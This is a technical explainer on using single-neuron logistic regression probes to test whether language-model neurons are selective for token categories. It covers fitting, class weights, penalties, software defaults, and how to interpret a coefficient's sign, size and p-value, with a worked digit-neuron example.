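# Logistic regression probes on single neurons as a test of selectivity for a token category

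## What are the neuron, the token category and the probe?

A single-neuron probe is a logistic regression with one input. Researchers who study the inner workings of language models use it to check whether a neuron tracks a category of text, such as digits, past-tense verbs or words in a French document. They record the neuron's output on many pieces of text, label each piece as inside or outside the category, and fit the regression to predict the label from the output. The fit gives a coefficient, and standard software also reports a p-value for it. Researchers treat a large coefficient with a tiny p-value as evidence that the neuron is "selective" for the category.

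This work is part of interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a trained network computes in terms a person can follow. The statistics are old and simple, and most of the difficulty comes from the terms used with them, especially "selective".

### Tokens and neurons

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary. A token is often a whole word, but not always. For example, "Harvard" is one token after a space and two ("Har" and "vard") without one (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*). How the text is cut matters because each observation in the regression is a token, not a word.

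In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, every token position carries a vector known as the residual stream, and each layer adds something to it. Attention brings in information from other positions. The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, works on each position by itself. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer one, applies a nonlinear function σ to every coordinate, and multiplies by another matrix to get back to the original size. Write h for the incoming vector and γ for a normalising step. The hidden layer in the middle is then

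$$a = \sigma\left(W_{\text{in}}\,\gamma(h) + b_{\text{in}}\right)$$

and the block adds $W_{\text{out}}\,a + b_{\text{out}}$ to the residual stream. A neuron is one coordinate of a. On each token it gives one number, its activation. There are a great many of them: among the models that Gurnee and colleagues studied, the smallest, with 70 million parameters, has about 12,000 neurons, and the largest, with 6.9 billion, about 524,000.

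Older work uses "neuron" more loosely. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, a survey by Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), counts any single dimension of any component's output as a neuron, so one layer of BERT base, an early transformer, has 768. But those 768 are coordinates of the residual stream, and there is much less reason to expect one of them to mean anything by itself.

### Why one coordinate might mean something

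*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives a symmetry argument that no individual coordinate of a model's word embeddings (the vectors that stand for tokens at the input) can be special. If all the embeddings are multiplied by an invertible matrix M, and the weights that come next are multiplied by its inverse, the new model computes exactly what the old one did, but its embedding coordinates are different numbers.

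The trick fails in the hidden layer because σ acts on each coordinate separately. For example, ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, so it maps the vector (1, −1) to (1, 0). If we first rotate the same vector by 45 degrees to (√2, 0), ReLU changes nothing, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The choice of axes therefore changes the computation. Elhage and colleagues call such axes a privileged basis, and treat having one as the minimum condition for asking what a neuron means. A privileged basis makes the model's features, the properties of the input that it represents, more likely to line up with single neurons, but does not guarantee that they will.

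There is recent evidence that the axes matter in practice. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of components that accounts for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B (choosing "are" after "The parents"). Sets of hidden-layer neurons were about 100 times smaller than sets of coordinates from the MLP's output, where the second matrix has already mixed the neurons together. With a better method for scoring each component, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the behaviour almost perfectly. They hypothesize that the privileged basis explains these results. Even if a small set of neurons accounts for a task, each neuron in it may have more than one meaning.

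However, a network can represent more features than it has dimensions, because a space of n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones. Features stored this way interfere with each other somewhat, but the interference does little harm when the features are rare and seldom occur together. Elhage and colleagues call this superposition. In one of their toy networks, five features shared two dimensions, arranged as a pentagon, once each was rare enough.

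A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features of the input. Superposition makes such neurons unavoidable, because when a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons must respond to more than one. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) rightly distinguishes polysemanticity from superposition, since a layer with no more features than neurons could still have polysemantic neurons if the features were not aligned with the neuron axes.

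Elhage and colleagues thought that clean neurons were rare in large language models, and many researchers concluded that they should stop looking at neurons. Wilam (2026) writes in *Calibrated concept profiles* that the field has largely moved on to reading a second model trained on the first, such as a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses activations as a larger set of features that are seldom active. He adds that this move gave up the advantages of a direct reading, which needs no second trained model and identifies parts of the original model that an experimenter can remove to see what they do. The single-neuron probe falls between these two approaches. It is a trained classifier, but it has so few parameters that its output is close to a direct reading.

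### Activations below zero

A neuron with a ReLU activation function can fairly be described as "firing" or not, on or off, because its activation is either positive or zero. The models in Gurnee and colleagues' study use GELU, a smoother function that dips to about −0.17 for moderately negative inputs. People often ignore this dip because it is small.

Gated activations are harder to ignore. The commonest, SwiGLU, is the design in PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen, three families of models that *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) names as adopters. Each neuron has two sets of input weights here, and so computes two numbers from the residual stream, $x_{\text{gate}}$ and $x_{\text{in}}$. Its activation is

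$$a = \text{Swish}(x_{\text{gate}})\cdot x_{\text{in}}, \qquad \text{Swish}(x) = \frac{x}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

A neuron's strong response can be positive or negative. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) points out that a large positive gate with a large negative $x_{\text{in}}$ gives a strongly negative activation, so the neuron subtracts its output vector from the residual stream instead of adding it.

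*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, across neurons and seven languages, the gate factor Swish($x_{\text{gate}}$) was positive about 25% of the time and the full product about 50%. The study then selected neurons whose gate values on one language overlapped little with their values on the others. Of the neurons it assigned to English, 63–72% had a negative mean on English text, so counting positive activations would have missed them.

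Logistic regression handles negative activations better than counting positive ones does, because it uses the activation's signed value. A neuron whose activation is −0.05 on French tokens and −0.25 on all others gets a positive coefficient for French. In a gated neuron, the probe can use either the gate or the product, and the results can differ. Below, "activation" means the product, which $W_{\text{out}}$ multiplies, unless a study measured something else.

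### The category and the probe

A token category is a set of token occurrences, rather than vocabulary entries, defined by a stated rule. Sometimes the rule depends only on the token, as with single digits, but often it also depends on context. For example, "read" is a past-tense verb only in some sentences, and "table" belongs to the category of French text only when it appears in a French document. Occurrences that satisfy the rule are positives, labeled 1, and all others in the dataset are negatives, labeled 0.

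Wilam points out that two prompts in such datasets can contain the same construct but differ in many other ways, which also affect the activation. A researcher therefore measures a distribution of the neuron's activation values over a population of text that the researcher chose.

A probe is a classifier that someone trains to predict a labelled property of the input from a model's internal activations. The model itself stays as it is. A linear probe on a whole layer of d neurons has the form

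$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 a_1 + \beta_2 a_2 + \dots + \beta_d a_d$$

where p is the predicted probability that the token belongs to the category, and the left-hand side is the log-odds. A single-neuron probe keeps one neuron and drops the rest:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 a.$$

Here β₀ is the intercept and β₁ the coefficient, or slope: the change in the log-odds for one unit more of activation.

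Because the probe has a single input, p either always rises with a or always falls with it. The probe therefore ranks tokens in the same order as the raw activation, or in reverse order. It cannot build a digit detector by combining partial information from many neurons, which is a known concern with larger probes.

### What "selective" can mean

Calling a neuron selective for digits may mean that its average activation is higher on digits than on other tokens, that it fires on most digits, or that it fires on little else. *Discovery of Natural Language Concepts in Individual Units of CNNs* (2019) uses a definition similar to the first, based on a unit's mean activation on sentences with a concept and its mean on sentences without it.

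The last two are claims about recall and precision. Recall is the share of the category's tokens on which the neuron fires, and precision is the share of the neuron's firings that occur on tokens in the category. Both need a threshold for "firing". Zero is the natural threshold for ReLU but a rather arbitrary one for the other activation functions.

A neuron can have high recall for a token category but low precision, or the reverse. Suppose 50 of 1,000 tokens are digits. One neuron fires on 48 of the digits and on 200 other tokens, so its recall is 96%, but its precision is only 19% (48 out of 248). Another neuron fires on 10 of the digits and nothing else, so its precision is 100% and its recall is 20%. If firing means an activation of 1 and silence means 0, both neurons have a higher mean activation on digits than on other tokens, with 0.96 against 0.21 for the first and 0.20 against 0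 for the second. Comparing means would therefore classify both as selective, even though they respond to digits very differently.

Some authors plainly intend the strict sense. The "unigram neurons" in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) each fire nearly every time a particular word or word fragment is the current token and hardly ever otherwise, which requires both high recall and high precision. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) avoids the threshold by ranking sentences from highest to lowest by a unit's value before the nonlinearity at the last token, then scoring how concentrated the positives are near the top. Below, selectivity means the degree to which a neuron responds to the category and nothing else, so a difference in means is not enough to establish it.

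In the probing literature, "selectivity" can also describe the probe instead of the neuron. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, worried that a probe might score well by memorising which words take which labels. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, trained the same kind of probe on those labels, and defined selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one. For part-of-speech tagging, a linear probe reached 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network was about as accurate on the real labels, at 97.3%, but it reached 92.8% on the random ones, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points.

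This quantity, called control-task selectivity from here on, is still in use. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, computed it for 25 models. Probes for grammatical inflection kept a gap of 0.4 to 0.6, on a scale where perfect accuracy is 1, while probes for a word's dictionary form had a gap near zero even in early layers where their accuracy was high. The measure is less useful for a single neuron. A probe with two parameters can memorise very little of a vocabulary, so its accuracy on random labels should stay near what always guessing the more common label would give, unless a few very frequent words dominate the data. A good score would show that the probe's accuracy doesn't come from memorising words, but not whether the neuron also fires on dates, prices and chapter headings.

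### From dense probes to one neuron

Researchers arrived at one-neuron probes by cutting down large ones. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, worked with recurrent networks, the generation before transformers, and trained a logistic regression on all dimensions of a representation at once. They then ranked the dimensions by the absolute size of their weights. To make the ranking usable they added two penalties to the loss:

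$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_i \log P_\theta(l_i \mid z_i) + \lambda_1\lVert\theta\rVert_1 + \lambda_2\lVert\theta\rVert_2^2$$

where $z_i$ is the representation of word i, $l_i$ its label and θ the weights. The λ₁ penalty drives most weights to zero and so favours a few specialised neurons. The λ₂ penalty spreads weight over groups of neurons that carry similar information. Statisticians call the combination an elastic net.

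In *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) applied the same ranking to BERT and three other models. A probe for parts of speech in BERT reached 95.9% accuracy when retrained on the top 400 of 9,984 dimensions, compared with 96.0% for a probe on all of them. Control-task selectivity rose from 14.5 to 31.7 points, so the smaller probe was memorising less.

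A neuron's weight in a dense probe is hard to interpret, however, because it measures what the neuron adds given all the other inputs. If two neurons carry the same signal, the penalties may split the weight between them or give nearly all of it to one. A neuron that would predict the category well alone can then rank too low.

Gurnee and colleagues trained k-sparse probes, which use at most k neurons, and varied k from 256 down to 1. Various scores can be used to pick the neurons, the simplest being the difference between a neuron's mean activation on positive examples and on negative ones. Whichever score they used, they then refitted a logistic regression on the chosen neurons. At k = 1 this is the single-neuron probe, and it led them to neurons that seem to be dedicated to French text or to code in the language Go. They judged the probe by its F1 score, which combines precision and recall,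 on text held out from the fitting, rather than by its coefficient.

Their aim was to find the best neuron for a category among thousands. A p-value is instead used to test whether a single neuron's association with the category could be due to chance. Other studies have run such tests with other statistics. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) counts how often each neuron is among the most important ones for each part of speech, and keeps it only if a chi-squared test gives a small p-value. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026), which studies models of tabular data, derives p-values from the mutual information between neurons and concepts and corrects for the number of tests.

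The version that uses a logistic coefficient and its p-value seems to have no founding paper. It is standard logistic regression with a neuron's activation as the predictor, where a medical study might use a dose or blood pressure.

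## How is the classifier fitted to one neuron?

The regression uses two numbers per token, an activation and a label. A researcher has to make several decisions before computing them. The first is the category rule, which must give every token in the corpus a label. "Digits" is too vague a rule, because some tokenizers keep "1997" as one token, and it is unclear whether that token counts. Gurnee and colleagues used two categories, tokens made up entirely of digits and tokens containing at least one digit, and found the tokens in each by matching patterns against the token strings.

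Categories that depend on context need labels from elsewhere. Part-of-speech labels came from an annotated corpus and were mapped onto the model's tokens. Programming-language labels came from a program that guesses a file's language, and only files for which its confidence was above 90% were kept. The regression treats every label as correct, so labelling errors usually make a neuron look like a worse detector than it is.

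The researcher then runs the model on whole passages, because a neuron's activation on a token depends on the text before it, and records the chosen neuron's activation at each position. Each row of the table holds an activation, a label and the name of the document. The researcher leaves out padding, the filler that brings short passages up to a fixed length.

The researcher puts some of the documents in a training set and the rest in a test set. Splitting by document is safer than splitting by token, which could put half the digits of a phone number in each set, so that the test partly repeats the training. A probe with two parameters fitted to thousands of tokens hardly overfits, so its training and test scores will usually be close. Held-out documents matter more when the researcher picked the neuron for its high score. If it scored highest of 12,000 neurons on one set of documents, its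 lead is probably partly luck, and the researcher can only find out how much by testing it on new documents.

### The likelihood and the Newton update

With a single input, it is easier to write α for the intercept and β for the slope (β₀ and β₁ in the earlier formula). The probe's predicted probability for token i, which has activation $a_i$, is

$$p_i = P(y_i = 1 \mid a_i) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(\alpha+\beta a_i))}$$

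where $y_i$ is the label. Fitting the probe means finding the α and β under which the observed labels are most probable. In practice, software maximises the logarithm of that probability, the log-likelihood:

$$\ell(\alpha,\beta) = \sum_i \left[\,y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\right].$$

A positive contributes $\log p_i$ to the log-likelihood and a negative contributes $\log(1-p_i)$, so confident mistakes lower it sharply. For example, a digit with a predicted probability of 0.9 contributes −0.1, while one with a predicted probability of 0.01 contributes −4.6.

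At the maximum, the derivatives with respect to α and β are both zero. This gives two conditions, known as the score equations:

$$\sum_i (y_i - p_i) = 0, \qquad \sum_i (y_i - p_i)\,a_i = 0.$$

In the first equation, the predicted probabilities add up to the number of positives. In the second, each token's activation is multiplied by its predicted probability, and these products add up to the total activation on the positives.

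No formula gives α and β directly, so software improves a guess step by step. Newton's method uses the slope of the log-likelihood at the current guess and also its curvature, which tells it how far to move. With $w_i = p_i(1-p_i)$, one update is

$$\begin{pmatrix}\alpha\\ \beta\end{pmatrix} \leftarrow \begin{pmatrix}\alpha\\ \beta\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}\sum w_i & \sum w_i a_i\\ \sum w_i a_i & \sum w_i a_i^2\end{pmatrix}^{-1} \begin{pmatrix}\sum (y_i-p_i)\\ \sum (y_i-p_i)\,a_i\end{pmatrix}.$$

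The vector on the right holds the two sums from the score equations, so the updates stop when both sums are zero. The matrix holds the curvature of the log-likelihood. A token's weight in the matrix is largest when its predicted probability is near one half and close to zero when the probe is nearly certain. The log-likelihood has a single peak, so any correct fitting method reaches the same answer. The exception is separation, where some cut-off on the activation perfectly divides positives from negatives and the likelihood keeps rising as β grows without limit.

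The whole procedure fits in a few lines of pseudocode:

```
for each document in the corpus:
    run the model
    for each token that is not padding:
        store document, a = activation of the neuron,
              y = 1 if the token satisfies the rule, else 0

train, test = split the rows by document

alpha, beta = 0, 0
repeat until alpha and beta stop changing:      # on train
    p = 1 / (1 + exp(-(alpha + beta * a)))
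    w = p * (1 - p)
    score = [sum(y - p), sum((y - p) * a)]
    curvature = [[sum(w),     sum(w * a)    ],
                 [sum(w * a), sum(w * a * a)]]
    (alpha, beta) += inverse(curvature) * score

on test: predict "in the category" where p > 0.5
         report precision and recall
```

### A running example

Suppose a researcher has recorded one neuron on 10,000 tokens, 500 of which are single digits. The neuron's activations are normally distributed within each group, with a mean of 1.2 on digits and 0.2 on other tokens, and a standard deviation of 0.5 in both groups. About a third of the non-digits then have negative activations, which is typical of a gated neuron.

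Newton's method starts at α = β = 0, where every token has a predicted probability of one half. The predicted number of digits is therefore 5,000, but the actual number is 500, so the first score is −4,500. The second score is the total activation on digits, 600, minus 1,250, which is half the total activation on all tokens. This gives −650. Solving the two equations gives α ≈ −1.96 and β ≈ 0.64. The first step mainly lowers α because digits are rare, and later steps make the slope steeper.

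As the amount of data grows, the fit approaches β = 4 and α ≈ −5.74, which the next section derives from the means, the variance and the share of digits. The predicted probability passes one half where −5.74 + 4a = 0, at an activation of 1.44. This is well above the average digit's activation of 1.2, where the predicted probability of a digit is only 28%, because non-digits are 19 times as common and some of them also reach that level.

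At the 1.44 cut-off, the probe correctly identifies about 159 of the 500 digits and wrongly labels about 64 other tokens as digits. Its precision is 71% and its recall is 32%. Its accuracy is 96.0%, only one percentage point higher than that of a probe that labeled every token "not a digit".

### Which activation to record

Gurnee and colleagues fitted their probes to activations after the GELU. The model writes linear combinations of these values to the residual stream, so they reasoned that a linear probe reads them in a way the network also can. When they plotted single neurons, however, they often used the values from before the GELU, because the values after it form a very large spike around zero.

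Whether the activation is read before or after the nonlinearity can affect even a probe with one input. ReLU maps all negative values to zero, so the probe can no longer tell those tokens apart. GELU can also reverse their order. It maps −0.75 to −0.17 but −3 to −0.004, so the token that was further below zero ends up with the higher activation. No single slope can restore the original order across all values. Slopes fitted before and after the nonlinearity are therefore not comparable.

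Adding a constant to every activation changes only α, so the fitted slope doesn't depend on where zero is. Some other ways of selecting neurons do depend on it. In *Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons*, Dong, Yan and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that distinguish a model's correct reasoning from its incorrect reasoning, and kept only those whose mean activation was positive in one case and negative in the other. They added to these activations to push the model towards correct answers, and without the filter, accuracy fell by about 10 points on two sets of competition mathematics problems. The filter may work well for that purpose, but it would discard the digit neuron above, whose two means are both positive.

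### Averaging over a span

Some categories, such as French text or names, can apply to a span of several tokens rather than to a single token. The researcher can still treat each token as an observation, or can take the neuron's mean or maximum activation over each span and fit the regression with one observation per span.

To find neurons for languages and programming languages, Gurnee and colleagues averaged each neuron's activations over each passage. They skipped the first 50 tokens of each source file, which often contain a licence notice instead of code. For compound words such as "social security", they used only the last token. For people's names, they used only the surname tokens, so that a first name would not reveal the person's gender.

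An average doesn't show which tokens produced it. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 1 on every French token, and another has an activation of 5 on French nouns, which make up a fifth of the tokens, and 0 on the rest. Both average 1 over a French passage. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a probe on the averages cannot distinguish a neuron for French from a neuron for French nouns, so they then recorded each token's activation for the neurons they had found. Using the maximum instead has a different problem, because a single odd token can make it high, and longer spans are more likely to contain one.

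Averaging also inflates the slope. If the digit neuron's activations were averaged over spans of four tokens, with independent noise on each token, the means would stay the same but the standard deviation would fall from 0.5 to 0.25. The fitted slope would rise from 4 to 16, although the neuron's response to each token hadn't changed. The noise on neighbouring tokens is seldom independent, so the real effect is smaller, but slopes for spans still aren't comparable with slopes for tokens.

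Averaging over a longer span can hide more of the variation between tokens. Dong and colleagues averaged each neuron's activation over an entire reasoning trace, which may contain correct steps, false starts and corrections. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, studied behaviours such as getting stuck in repetition, and averaged over a window of tokens relevant to the behaviour. Their result therefore depends partly on how they chose the window.

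### Class weights

When positives are rare, many researchers give them extra weight in the log-likelihood. The "balanced" setting of *LogisticRegression* in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, weights each class in inverse proportion to its frequency. In the running example, each digit gets a weight of 10 and each non-digit token about 0.53, so the two groups have equal total weight.

The slope stays at 4 because the log-odds in this example are a straight line in the activation. Only the intercept changes, from −5.74 to −2.80, which lowers the cut-off from 1.44 to 0.70. The probe now correctly labels about 421 digits as digits, but also mislabels 1,507 other tokens as digits. Recall rises from 32% to 84%, while precision falls from 71% to 22%. With real data, the log-odds are rarely an exact straight line, so the weights usually affect the slope too.

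Gurnee and colleagues used balanced weights for all their classifiers, which affects F1. In the running example, the same neuron has an F1 of 0.44 without weights and 0.35 with them, and a cut-off near 1.2 would give 0.52. F1 therefore partly reflects where the fit puts the cut-off, and comparisons between studies need to take this into account.

Weights also make the ordinary p-value unreliable. A program that treats them as counts calculates as if the data contained 5,000 digits instead of 500, which makes the slope seem more certain than it is.

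### Standardising and penalties

To standardise an activation, a researcher subtracts the neuron's mean activation and divides by its standard deviation, both calculated on the training set. The slope then gives the change in log-odds per standard deviation. In the running example, the standard deviation over all tokens is about 0.55, so the standardised slope is 2.18. Standardising does not change the predictions or the p-value if the classifier is fitted without a penalty.

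Standardising makes neurons with different ranges easier to compare, but the standardised slope depends on the mix of tokens. If half the tokens were digits, the overall standard deviation would be 0.71 and the standardised slope would be 2.83, while the raw slope would still be 4.

A penalty subtracts something from the log-likelihood that grows with the size of the slope. With an L2 penalty, the quantity to maximise is

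$$\ell(\alpha,\beta) - \frac{\beta^2}{2C}$$

where a smaller C means a stronger penalty. The second score equation becomes $\sum_i (y_i-p_i)\,a_i = \beta/C$, which a slope closer to zero satisfies. At C = 1, the running example's slope shrinks only from 4 to about 3.93, because 10,000 tokens easily outweigh the penalty.

However, the amount of shrinkage depends on the units. If a second neuron behaves identically except that its activations are ten times smaller, its unpenalised slope is 40 and its predictions are the same as the first neuron's. The same penalty at C = 1 reduces that slope to about 19, because the penalty grows with the square of the slope. Someone comparing the two fits would conclude that the second neuron is a weaker detector, although the neurons differ only in scale. This is the main reason to standardise before a penalised fit. After standardising, both neurons have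 a slope of about 2.17.

An L1 penalty subtracts λ|β| instead, and can make the slope exactly zero. According to the documentation of statsmodels, a Python package for statistical modelling, a coefficient can be zero only if the log-likelihood's derivative there is no larger than λ. With β = 0 in the running example, every token has a predicted probability of 5%, so the expected total activation on digits is 5% of 2,500, or 125. The actual total is 600, and the derivative is the difference, 475. The slope is therefore zero if λ is at least 475 and nonzero otherwise.

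Wang and colleagues used the L1 penalty to choose neurons. They fitted a penalised classifier to many neurons at once, kept those with positive weights, and ranked them by weight when they needed a fixed number. Dong and colleagues considered probe weights unreliable and compared mean activations instead. When they switched their method back to probe weights, its accuracy on one set of mathematics problems fell from 60.87% to 43.48%. These percentages fit a test of only 23 problems, so the drop would be just four problems, which is weak evidence. On another set, steering with probe weights did better than their own method. The disagreement over choosing neurons by weight doesn't affect a single-neuron probe, which has only one weight. Such a probe usually needs no penalty except under separation.

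A penalty invalidates the textbook p-value. That p-value comes from comparing the slope with its standard error, which estimates how much the slope would vary between samples. The formula assumes that the slope maximises the log-likelihood without a penalty. A penalised slope is pulled towards zero and varies less between samples. Under an L1 penalty, it may be exactly zero in many samples, so its distribution can be far from the bell curve that the usual test assumes.

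### What the software does by default

Popular packages can fit different slopes to the same activations because their defaults for logistic regression differ. According to its current documentation, scikit-learn applies an L2 penalty with C = 1 by default. Since version 1.8, users switch the penalty off by setting C to infinity, and the older `penalty` argument is due to be removed in version 1.10. The fitted object holds the slope, the intercept and the number of iterations, but no standard errors or p-values.

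Older scripts may behave differently because, before version 0.22, scikit-learn's default solver was liblinear, which penalises the intercept as well as the slope. This can shift the cut-off for a rare category, whose intercept is far from zero.

Scikit-learn omits p-values deliberately. On the project's mailing list, the data scientist Jake VanderPlas explained that statistical modelling estimates parameters, whereas machine learning predicts outputs and mostly ignores what is inside the model (VanderPlas, in *Calculate p-value, the measure of statistical significance, in scikit-learn*). He placed scikit-learn in the second camp and referred the person asking to statsmodels. He would presumably give the same advice to users of the single-neuron probe, because the probe comes from machine learning but testing whether a coefficient differs from zero is a statistical problem.

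By default, statsmodels fits a logistic regression by plain maximum likelihood, using Newton's method starting from zeros, and its results include p-values and a summary table. The penalised fit is a separate command. The user has to add the intercept, which the package's example code does with `add_constant`. Without it, the running example would show a significant negative slope for a neuron that is more active on digits. At β = 0 the second score is −650, as in the first Newton step, so with α fixed at zero the fit can improve only if β becomes negative.

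An L1 fit in statsmodels needs similar care. The package still computes a covariance matrix, and from it standard errors, for the nonzero coefficients. But the contributor who described the feature's design in a mailing-list discussion, *Regularized Likelihood models?* (2012), wrote that the usual t and F tests no longer apply after such a fit.

Those who prefer to stay with scikit-learn can use bootstrapping, as *Linear Models* in its user guide suggests. They refit the probe on many random resamples of the data and see how much the slope varies. For a neuron, it makes sense to resample whole documents, for the same reason that the training and test sets are split by document.

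## What do the sign, size and p-value of the coefficient say?

The odds of the category rise with the activation if the coefficient is positive and fall if it is negative. The digit neuron in the running example has a coefficient of 4, so a token with a higher activation is more likely to be a digit. If the researcher swapped the labels to predict non-digits, the coefficient would be −4.

### Why the sign is ambiguous

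A ReLU neuron's activation is never below zero, so a positive slope means that the neuron is more active on the category and a negative slope means that it is less active. If activations can be negative, a higher activation can mean that the neuron is less active. For example, −0.05 is higher than −0.25 but closer to zero.

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* sorts neurons whose activations distinguish one language from the others into four patterns. In the first, only the target language produces positive activations, and in the second, only the target language produces negative ones. In the other two, the activations for every language are all positive or all negative, but those for the target language are separate from those for the other languages. The table gives invented mean activations for a neuron that distinguishes French in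 each pattern.

| Pattern | Mean on French | Mean on other languages | Sign of the slope for French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only French positive | 0.90 | −0.10 | + |
| Only French negative | −0.20 | 0.50 | − |
| All positive, French higher | 1.50 | 0.50 | + |
| All positive, French lower | 0.50 | 1.50 | − |
| All negative, French nearer zero | −0.05 | −0.25 | + |
| All negative, French further from zero | −0.25 | −0.05 | − |

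A neuron's slope can be negative because its activation is below zero only on French, because it responds more weakly to French than to other languages, or because its activation is slightly negative on every language and most negative on French. A positive slope is just as ambiguous, since a neuron can have one when its activation is near zero on French and clearly negative on other languages.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the neurons that the study assigned to French had an average activation of 1.13 on French text and −0.03 on the other languages, so a probe for French would typically find a positive slope. The neurons it assigned to English averaged 0.05 on English and 0.69 on the other languages, so a probe for English would typically find a negative slope. The negative slope means that these neurons are less active on English than on the other languages, not that their activations on English are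 negative. When the researchers set these neurons to zero, the model's prediction loss on English Wikipedia text rose by only 0.01, but when they replaced the activations with the average from the other languages, the loss rose by 1.47. The neurons seem to matter for English mainly because they stay near zero on it, and "active on languages other than English" may describe many of them better than "English neuron".

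Small negative values still deserve attention. In *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) picked about 1% of the neurons in each layer of three recent models, choosing those whose values before the nonlinearity were furthest from a normal distribution. Setting only the negative values of these neurons to zero made the models much worse at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. As a control, the researchers did the same to a much larger group of other neurons, 40% of each layer in Llama. This damaged the model's general ability to predict text by the same amount but left its grammar largely intact. A slope that comes mostly from differences below zero may therefore reflect something the model uses.

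In a gated neuron, the sign of the coefficient is also partly a convention. The activation is Swish($x_{\text{gate}}$) times $x_{\text{in}}$, and Gerstner and Schütze point out that reversing the signs of both the weights that produce $x_{\text{in}}$ and the neuron's output weights doesn't change what the neuron adds to the residual stream. It does reverse the sign of every activation, and therefore of the probe's slope, so the slope's sign is meaningful only alongside the output weights. The sign of the gate value can't be reversed this way, because the gate value passes through the nonlinearity, so the signs in the study of language neurons are not arbitrary in this way.

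The same problem affects coordinates of the residual stream, which some older work also calls neurons. Sweeney (2026) proves in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* that, in models that use the normalising step RMSNorm, such as Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, flipping the sign of any of these coordinates leaves the output unchanged if the weights that read and write it are adjusted to match. Probes on two copies of a model that behave identically could therefore have coefficients with opposite signs.

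Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, treat the two signs as separate responses, counting each gated neuron as two features, one for positive activations and one for negative. They show that large positive and large negative activations come from two nearly perpendicular directions in the input, so a neuron's negative activations may be unrelated to its positive ones. When they used a neuron's activation to predict whether a feature of a second, trained model was active, they reported the larger of the AUC and 1 − AUC, since the feature could match either sign. This is sensible for finding matches, but the result can never be below 0.5, so even a useless neuron will usually score slightly above 0.5.

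A researcher can remove most of the ambiguity by reporting the neuron's mean activation on positives and on negatives next to the slope.

### Where the size comes from

The slope of 4 in the running example follows from Bayes' rule. Let π be the share of positives, and let $f_1$ and $f_0$ be the densities of the activation on positives and on negatives. The log-odds that a token with activation a belongs to the category are

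$$\log\frac{P(y=1\mid a)}{P(y=0\mid a)} = \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} + \log\frac{f_1(a)}{f_0(a)}.$$

Suppose both densities are normal, with means μ₁ and μ₀ and the same standard deviation σ. The constants in front of the two densities cancel, which leaves

$$\log\frac{f_1(a)}{f_0(a)} = \frac{(a-\mu_0)^2-(a-\mu_1)^2}{2\sigma^2} = \frac{\mu_1-\mu_0}{\sigma^2}\,a - \frac{\mu_1^2-\mu_0^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

The a² terms cancel too, because the variances are equal. The log-odds are therefore exactly a straight line in a, which is the form that logistic regression assumes, with

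$$\beta = \frac{\mu_1-\mu_0}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \alpha = \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} - \frac{\mu_1^2-\mu_0^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

For the digit neuron, β = (1.2 − 0.2)/0.25 = 4 and α = −2.94 − 2.80 = −5.74. The share of positives affects only α, so class weights changed the intercept in this example but not the slope.

*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) found that a neuron's activations on a single concept look roughly normal, and that different concepts usually have different means. This supports the normal model for a narrow category such as single digits. The model is harder to justify for the negatives, because they usually include many concepts, and a mixture of normal distributions with different means isn't normal. Some neurons, such as those Kong and colleagues studied, also have activations that are far from normal over ordinary text. The derivation is best treated as a guide to what β measures.

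### Odds ratios and AUC

Raising e to the power of the slope gives the odds ratio, the factor by which the odds of the category change when the activation rises by one unit. For the digit neuron, it is e⁴ ≈ 55. The probability of a digit does not rise by a constant factor. It is 0.7% at an activation of 0.2, 28% at 1.2 and 96% at 2.2, so the first one-unit rise multiplies it by about 40 and the second by only 3.4.

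The odds ratio of 55 also depends on the size of one unit. For this neuron, one unit is two within-class standard deviations, which is the distance between the average non-digit and the average digit. An increase of one standard deviation raises the log-odds by βσ = 4 × 0.5 = 2, which gives an odds ratio of e² ≈ 7.4.

Under the normal model, this standardised slope equals the gap between the means in standard deviations:

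$$\beta\sigma = \frac{\mu_1-\mu_0}{\sigma} = d.$$

Statisticians call d the standardised difference, or Cohen's d. It leads directly to the AUC, the probability that a random positive has a higher activation than a random negative. The difference between two such activations is normal with mean μ₁ − μ₀ and variance 2σ², so the probability that it is above zero is

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_1-\mu_0}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\beta\sigma}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

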